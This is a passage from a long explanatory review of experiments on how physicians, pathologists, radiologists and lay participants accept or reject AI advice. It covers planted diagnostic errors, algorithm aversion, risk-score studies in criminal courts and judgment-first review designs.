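Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

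These averages understate the effect of the errors because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with flawed advice made the right first choice in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. On that assumption, the errors prevented a correct diagnosis in nearly three in ten of the flawed cases, but physicians still got most of them right.

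The trial had no untrained comparison group, as Sánchez points out, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, so the result doesn't show that the course was useless.

### Would a wrong colleague do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a more basic objection to the trial, which was that any wrong information would have lowered the physicians' scores, whether it came from a person or a machine. If so, the trial measured how physicians respond to bad advice in general, and the effect should not be called "automation bias".

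The trial can't test Zwaan and colleagues' claim that flawed advice would lower scores just as much if it came from a human, because all of its advice came from ChatGPT. Testing the claim would take two more groups of physicians, one given the same flawed recommendations and the other the same unflawed ones, both presented as a human colleague's opinion. If the flawed version lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 5 under the colleague's, the other 9 points would be due to the ChatGPT label. A fifth group given no advice would show whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than none.

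Such a trial would have to be large because it would estimate the difference between two falls in accuracy. To do that as precisely as Qazi and colleagues estimated one fall, it would need about 44 physicians in each of the four advised groups, or 176 altogether.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. Sánchez reports that in an experiment of this type, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion also made similar use of human and AI advice. They didn't know their human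 adviser, though, and doctors might give more weight to a colleague they know.

The evidence so far favours Zwaan and colleagues' view of the cause, but that offers little reassurance about human review. A doctor who would accept a wrong suggestion from anybody will also accept it from software, and a faulty program can repeat its mistake in many hospitals at once.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

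Clinicians sometimes learn what happened to their patients, which can show them that a tool is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 participants to test whether physicians would notice a tool's errors this way.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, all with the same invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

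| Experiment | AI's label | Share given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the low label. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five of those ten patients did not recover but would have with the drug.

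The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 patients with the high label and saw about 16 recover, but treated only 11 with the low label and saw about 8 recover. Anyone who only counts recoveries after treatment will think the drug works twice as well in the first group. Judging the drug's effect requires comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, and a physician who treats nearly everyone with the high label sees few untreated patients to compare.

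The physicians had some reason to keep trusting the labels. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time, so equal rates were not decisive evidence against the AI. Chance is a poor explanation for the second experiment. Lucky and unlucky runs should mostly cancel out across 118 physicians, yet on average the physicians still rated a useless drug as around half effective or better.

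The task also left out nearly everything a physician would normally use, such as the patient's history, other illnesses and test results. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, and they think most probably assumed that someone had. The experiments had no group whose labels came from a human. But internet volunteers made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task, in which the researchers did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. That result fits the argument Zwaan and colleagues made about ChatGPT.

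### How much wrong advice gets through

How often clinicians accept wrong advice varies widely between experiments, partly because researchers count acceptance differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, reports a rate of 7%. In that experiment, 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI was a working model with no planted errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

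An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a participant who had been correct alone followed the AI's wrong advice and became wrong. In 29, the advice corrected a participant who had been wrong. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but the estimates became more accurate overall. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

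The 7% is hard to compare with the mammogram results because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was initially wrong. Among cases where the AI was wrong and the participant was initially right, the share of answers overturned must be higher. But pathologists who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same number, so some of the 38 might have crossed the 25% line without any AI. A control group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how many.

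Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half the images. Participants made 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In these cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the images, their estimates moved closer to the AI's number when they were hurried. Time pressure may therefore make accepted errors worse without making them more common, although 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

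*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, even though after every case they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

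Before learning the answer, participants rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale, and they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones. A hospital that relied on a trust survey would therefore have concluded that these clinicians could tell good advice from bad, even though they missed half of the errors.

Participants were about three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. The formula for the accuracy of reviewed decisions implies that a reviewer with that ratio improves on yes/no advice only if the advice is less than about 75% accurate. This may overstate how much participants would improve on the advice, since rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which slightly inflates both rejection rates.

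Dermatologists hardly responded to AI advice in an experiment by Küper and colleagues (2025), *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The 223 participants rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made its ratings wrong for five of the images. On Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only 10% of the time, and kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong 86% of the time.

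The dermatologists gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 82 of 569 opportunities, or 14%, but they resisted right advice even more than wrong advice. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which treated any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could lose a right answer by moving towards the middle, but usually had to cross it to gain one. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%, whereas adopting every AI rating would have raised it to 79%.

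The dermatologists' results probably differed from the radiologists' partly because the dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's rating, while the radiologists had the AI's suggestion in front of them as they graded each mammogram. The tasks and participants also differed, so the two experiments can't show how much the order mattered.

### Physicians who improved on poor advice

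Most of these experiments treat advice as something to accept or reject, but in treatment decisions clinicians can often modify it into something better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases each. The physicians had to choose how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give. A panel of five experts had rated every possible combination beforehand.

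The advice came from a real model and was poor on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommended treatment would have made an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that poor advice helped, but it does show that physicians who see poor advice can still make better choices than the model recommends.

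When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Some physicians said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw the advice chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This difference was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

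A radiologist given a wrong BI-RADS category has less room to adjust it, since the neighbouring category may also be wrong. The comparison suggests that clinicians cope better with wrong advice when it is close to correct and they can adjust it, and that this may not show up in experiments with yes/no answers.

### Whether experience protects

Experience helped the radiologists who read mammograms with the invented AI, but it only partly protected them from wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded 45.5% of mammograms correctly, more than twice the share of the inexperienced. They also did slightly better than the inexperienced when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply ignoring the system.

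Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less reliable result in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested software that looks for signs of autism in children's records. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. But only two of the cases came with a wrong suggestion, and clinicians made about ten decisions on them, so one or two different answers would have changed the percentages a lot.

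In other experiments, experience seems to make clinicians rely less on AI advice, which helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists were slightly better at keeping their right answers and slightly worse at accepting corrections. Dermatologists with more than five years in the field gained no more accuracy from the AI than those with less.

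Experience probably protects clinicians from wrong advice to the extent that it gives them their own evidence about the case. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can see something in the image that contradicts the AI's suggestion. The physicians who prescribed the invented drug had over ten years of practice on average, but they couldn't use that experience in the task, and they made the same mistakes as the internet volunteers. If this is right, a hospital can't count on a senior reviewer to catch a tool's errors when the reviewer can't interpret the data it analyses.

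### From the experiment to the hospital

Planted errors are usually much more common than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong 12 times in 40 for the radiologists, 11 in 21 for the nurses and 3 in 6 for the physicians who got altered ChatGPT recommendations. Researchers plant this many errors because studying rare ones takes far more cases. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist has to read about 600 mammograms to see 12 errors, the number that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40.

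The overall fall in accuracy depends on how many errors the researchers planted, so it can't be applied to a hospital. The share of errors that clinicians correct is more useful. If very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the errors of a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases, about one error in every 100 mammograms would go uncorrected. But the share corrected may be lower in a hospital if reviewers who seldom see errors stop looking for them.

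Planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Küper and colleagues randomly chose which five images would get wrong ratings, whereas real tools tend to fail on harder cases, which reviewers also find difficult. In records of 6,928 past patients, the sepsis model's recommendations looked better overall than the treatments clinicians had chosen. This advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal signs or a wide range of plausible treatments, for whom a doctor would most want help.

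Other features of the experiments could exaggerate over-reliance. A mistake on a written case harms nobody, so a volunteer may check less carefully than a doctor treating a patient. The doctor also has more chances to notice an error, by repeating a test, asking a colleague or examining the patient again later. An experiment built around wrong advice is also bound to find more over-reliance than one that isn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight on average.

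Results from one specialty may not apply to another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* cites an automation-bias experiment from an adjacent field but warns against treating it as direct evidence about heart surgeons.

None of these experiments followed patients, so they can't show how often an accepted error would have done harm. A pathologist who wrongly estimates that a sample is above the 25% threshold may send it for a DNA test even though it has too few tumour cells for the test. The test may then miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong drug. Whether that happens depends on what the laboratory checks before it runs the test, but the experiment ended before that stage, when the pathologist entered an estimate.

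## Experiments in which people reject correct AI advice

In experiments on under-reliance, researchers usually give people advice that is better than what those people would manage alone, and measure how much of it they use. Ignoring the advice is therefore a mistake on average, though not in every case.

### Betting against a better model

Dietvorst and colleagues asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast the student's percentile rank in the class. A statistical model used the same facts to forecast the same students' ranks.

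The researchers first randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, and another made its own forecasts and saw how they turned out. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

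The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own less accurate forecasts did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

The same thing happened in two experiments in which people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, even though the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Across all five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a person, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was clear in three of the four experiments that allow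 the comparison, and could be due to chance in the fourth.

The effect was not always large. In the bigger airline experiment, some participants expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the same experiment also started out expecting far too much. Those with no experience of the task thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would place 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2. Those who saw both perform expected about half as many, 16 for the model and 9 for themselves. Their estimates were more accurate, and on average they still expected the model to do better, but they were less likely to choose it than those with no experience.

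Telling people a tool's error rate before they use it might make its errors less surprising, but this may not be enough to get them to accept correct advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew roughly how accurate their AI was and still rarely accepted its corrections.

### People who preferred the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a seemingly opposite result. They measured the weight people give to advice, which is the share of the distance from their first answer to the advice that they move. Someone who guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

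In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The weights were 37% and 21% when they predicted how songs would do in the charts, and 38% and 26% when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly reached through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

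People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. Participants should have averaged the stranger's guess with their own, giving it a weight of 50%. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess that they should have adopted the algorithm's advice outright, giving it a weight of 100%. They gave the stranger's guess a weight of 24% and the algorithm's advice 34%, which were 26 and 66 percentage points too low.

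Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But the study used only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence about experts in general.

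### What separates the two results

Whether participants had seen the algorithm perform helps explain why the two papers reached different results. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen it perform, whereas Logg and colleagues never showed participants how it had performed. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any feedback, 66% of participants bet on the algorithm instead of themselves. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent economic experiments, likewise treats aversion and appreciation as responses to circumstances rather than fixed attitudes to machines.

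Whether people choose the algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the rerun, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, 22 percentage points more than chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the payment. People paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target than five, became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and were less likely to choose the model.

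Irlenbusch's survey describes several experiments on why people reject algorithms. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often made hiring decisions themselves instead of leaving them to a more efficient algorithm, because they overestimated their own skill at recruiting. Explaining how the algorithm weighed each applicant's characteristics did not make managers more willing to use it, but showing them their own errors did. Jung and Seiter found that time pressure made people less sure of their own forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's. This is a problem for hospitals and courts, because conditions that make reviewers accept more good advice, such as haste and self-doubt, may also make them accept more bad advice.

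People may also want to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to anyone else, human or AI. Ivanova-Stenzel found that participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. This preference could explain why people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

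The effect of feedback is less clear. Irlenbusch cites forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which experience and feedback reduced algorithm aversion, whereas in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments feedback caused it. One possible reason is that a single bad forecast shows people that the model makes mistakes, but they need many comparisons to learn that it makes fewer than they do. If so, a reviewer who has used a good tool for a week may trust it less than one who has used it for a year. Neither set of experiments tested this directly.

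### When rejecting advice hides its quality

People in many jobs don't get the feedback that these experiments provided. A doctor who decides against a biopsy usually gets no result to compare with the AI's recommendation. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan of the business school ESMT Berlin. In the model, a person supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions and updates their opinion of it as they go. They learn whether the machine was right only when they decide to act.

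With a biopsy as the action, there are four possibilities:

| AI recommends | Doctor decides | What the doctor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Biopsy | Whether both were right or both were wrong |
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | Which of them was right |
| No biopsy | No biopsy | Nothing |

Doctors need cases in which they and the AI disagree to find out whether it is better than they are, but when they reject its advice to do a biopsy, there is no biopsy result to show who was right. Suppose the AI recommends biopsies for 40 patients whom the doctor thinks are healthy, and 12 of them have cancer. The doctor sends all 40 home and doesn't find out that the AI was right about those 12 unless their cancers are discovered later. Without that information, the doctor has no reason to treat the next such recommendation differently.

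De Véricourt and Gurkan show that even without any prejudice against algorithms, a supervisor in this position can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The supervisor can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better.

This result is theoretical, so it shows what could happen, not how often it does. It also can't explain Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, because their participants saw the true result after every practice forecast and still turned away from the model. What a hospital should do depends on why its doctors reject good advice. If they reject it because they never see the outcomes, the hospital can trace what later happened to patients they chose not to biopsy. If they reject it because they have seen the tool make mistakes, seeing more outcomes will also show them more mistakes, and the hospital would need to show how often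 the doctors erred on the same patients.

### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

Most of the experiments so far tested amateurs on unfamiliar tasks, but Agarwal and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 real patients. For each reading, the researchers varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They trained the radiologists beforehand on 50 examples of the AI's output. Many of the conditions the radiologists looked for have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

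The 2019 AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate still. Yet radiologists who saw the AI's predictions were on average no more accurate than those who did not, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history slightly improved the radiologists' accuracy, which confirms that they had useful information the AI lacked.

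When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not simply ignore it. Seeing the prediction improved their readings when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It made their readings worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

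Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists' estimates with what Bayes' rule would give. One of the two errors they found was that radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it should have had, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the average weights the researchers estimated, an AI flag that should raise a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis from 70% to 95% would raise it only to about 79%.

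The AI's predictions made some readings worse because radiologists treated each prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting the predictions wastes good advice, but it can't by itself explain this harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct estimate.

This error can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and the AI puts one patient's risk at 30%. Taken alone, that is a reason to be more suspicious than usual. But the radiologist has noticed a worrying shadow on the image and already puts the risk at 60%. The AI usually gives a much higher number when a shadow like that is disease, so a prediction of 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who forgets that the prediction already takes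 the shadow into account will treat 30% as a further sign of disease and raise the estimate.

The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI put the risk between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by where treating the AI as independent would lead, and measured how far the AI's prediction actually moved radiologists towards or away from the specialists' verdict:

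| Where treating the AI as independent leads | Share of readings | Actual change in the radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not far enough | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the verdict |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The large improvement in a quarter of the readings and the smaller deterioration in the rest almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares. An average effect of zero therefore does not mean that the AI made no difference to patients.

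Only 16% of the radiologists who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust does not seem to be the cause. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The radiologists seem to have tried to use the predictions but misjudged how much they added. This is not surprising, since judging how much new information a prediction contains requires knowing what the AI usually predicts for similar images.

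Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it would be best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For one common finding, radiologists would read about half the cases if missing a diagnosis were considered harmful enough. A newer AI would change that share, but radiologists might still make the same reasoning errors. The better the AI, the more accuracy they lose by giving its prediction a quarter of the proper weight.

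These results seem to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which most radiologists followed wrong suggestions from an invented AI. One difference is that the invented AI gave a BI-RADS category, which the radiologist could adopt unchanged, while a probability of 30% still leaves the radiologist to decide. The experiments also measured different things, and radiologists can give advice too little weight overall but still accept many of its errors.

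### Predicting who will reoffend

Researchers have run similar experiments on risk scores, mostly with members of the public instead of judges. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked people to predict, with a machine's advice, whether real defendants would reoffend. The advice changed few of their predictions.

The researchers then paid participants to imitate the high stakes of a courtroom. Participants followed the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or for avoiding one particular kind of error. People who want to be right and still ignore the advice presumably don't believe that it would help them. A court could get reviewers to follow the advice despite their doubts by rewarding agreement, but they would then have less reason to look for the machine's errors, which is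 their job.

Incentives worked better in an experiment by Greiner and colleagues that Irlenbusch describes. People paid by performance relied on an algorithm more than people on a fixed wage. Incentives for accuracy may work only when people already think the algorithm is good, but the tasks in the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared people's predictions with and without a risk assessment. The assessment made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the assessment alone. It also tended to raise the risk they assigned to Black defendants and lower the risk they assigned to white defendants. Testing the assessment alone would not reveal this difference, because it arises from how people use the assessment. Green and Chen conclude that courts should judge risk assessments by their effect on human decisions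 rather than by how well they predict in theory.

The participants had no legal training, and their answers did not affect real defendants. A judge also knows things about a defendant that a short written summary leaves out, so a judge's overrides might be better than the participants', or at least based on better reasons.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also be more willing to accept advice that confirms what they already believe about a group of people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, each with 605 to 1,345 participants. Participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype.

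The evidence for selective adherence is inconsistent. Members of the public showed the pattern, but they treated advice from a human expert in much the same way. The civil servants in the final experiment did not show it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants more alert to the danger. If they are right, people can suppress selective adherence when they are thinking about it, but the experiment could not establish why the civil servants differed.

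With selective adherence, one reviewer could over-rely and under-rely on advice at the same time. For example, a judge might see high-risk labels on 50 defendants from each of two ethnic groups, with 30 labels right and 20 wrong in each group. If the judge accepts all 50 labels for the group they consider dangerous, they jail 20 people who would not have reoffended. If they then reject half of the other group's labels roughly at random, they free 10 people whom the tool had wrongly labelled, but also 15 who go on to reoffend.

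This judge corrects none of the tool's errors in one group and half of them in the other. Only a comparison between the groups would show this, because the judge's overall override rate of 25 labels in 100 looks like moderate and independent review. Training the judge to trust the tool more would reduce the mistaken releases, but it would not help the 20 people wrongly jailed and would probably increase their number. Training the judge to trust it less might have the opposite effect.

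### Which error dominates when the AI is better

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some idea of how often under-reliance is the larger problem. On average, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger.

On yes/no decisions where the AI was more accurate than people, those who received its advice still did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance. If they had accepted all of its advice, including the mistakes, they would have matched its accuracy. Over-reliance can keep reviewers from improving on a better AI, but they can only do worse than it by rejecting correct advice.

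The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used AI that is now several years old. Current systems would be more accurate on many of the same tasks, while people would be no better than before, so AI will now be more accurate than people on some tasks where it used to be less accurate.

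## Experiments that compare designs of human review

A change in how reviewers work usually affects both over-reliance and under-reliance. If a hospital makes its doctors more suspicious of sepsis alerts, they will dismiss more false alarms and probably more true ones. A trial must therefore measure both errors to show why one review design works better than another. Several trials so far measured only one of them or produced only an overall score.

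### Answering before seeing the advice

In judgment-first review, reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, and may then revise it. This is meant to reduce over-reliance, because someone who has already looked for evidence should be more likely to notice when the advice contradicts it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of this approach. It compared cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, with simply showing them an explanation of each recommendation. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more. But people tended to trust and prefer the designs with which they performed worse, so a hospital that let its staff choose their favorite might end up with a worse design. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys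 hard thinking, so the reviewers who most need a push to think may gain the least.

### A heart-sound tool that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested judgment-first review with an AI tool that got worse during use. Forty-eight participants classified each of 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the AI's verdict to help them. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in the early years of supervised practice, and 11 were experienced doctors.

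The researchers told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate. In fact, they had edited its verdicts so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Each sound came with a picture of its waveform, but for the last ten the picture came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard each sound, and the other half made their own judgment before they saw the verdict.

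Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants would have done better by accepting every verdict. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the judgment-first group's initial answers. Review therefore failed the stricter standard when the tool worked well, because people made its results worse, and the more lenient one when the tool worked badly, because people would have done better without it.

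Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

Judgment-first review did not help. The two groups did about equally well over all 40 sounds. In the last block, the judgment-first group was right 52% of the time, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing, while the group that saw the verdict first was right 65% of the time. That gap is uncertain because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in a single block about one time in eleven. However, the analysis across all four blocks showed that the two groups responded differently as the AI got worse.

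In the judgment-first group, people's confidence in their initial answers fell from block to block, although those answers did not get significantly worse. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

Given that figure, deferring was reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, believes the AI is right about 96%, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. In 1,000 cases, the doctor would expect to disagree with the AI 224 times, and the AI would be right in 192 of those. The doctor should then defer whenever they disagree, and recording an answer first doesn't change that.

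The number of disagreements should have changed it. This doctor would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two sounds in ten, and with an AI that is always wrong on about eight in ten. A busy doctor may not keep count, but judgment-first review records every initial answer, so a hospital could count the disagreements. This may be a better reason to adopt the design than any effect on individual decisions. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a physician under time pressure to detect a failing tool.

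The experiment has limits. Participants couldn't examine a patient or look at other test results, and the AI's accuracy fell faster than most real tools' would. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong verdicts alone.

### When seeing the advice first helps

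Other researchers have found that judgment-first review does protect people from wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked members of the public and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Physicians deferred most when the suggestion came first and included an explanation written by a language model. Columbia DBMI, the university department that led the work, describes the results in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

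A trial with better advice found, if anything, the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group first worked out their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then entered them into the system for a second opinion. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

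| Condition | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | Not compared |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not compared |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that fits this result, in which suggestions from diagnostic software helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis and did little for those who had.

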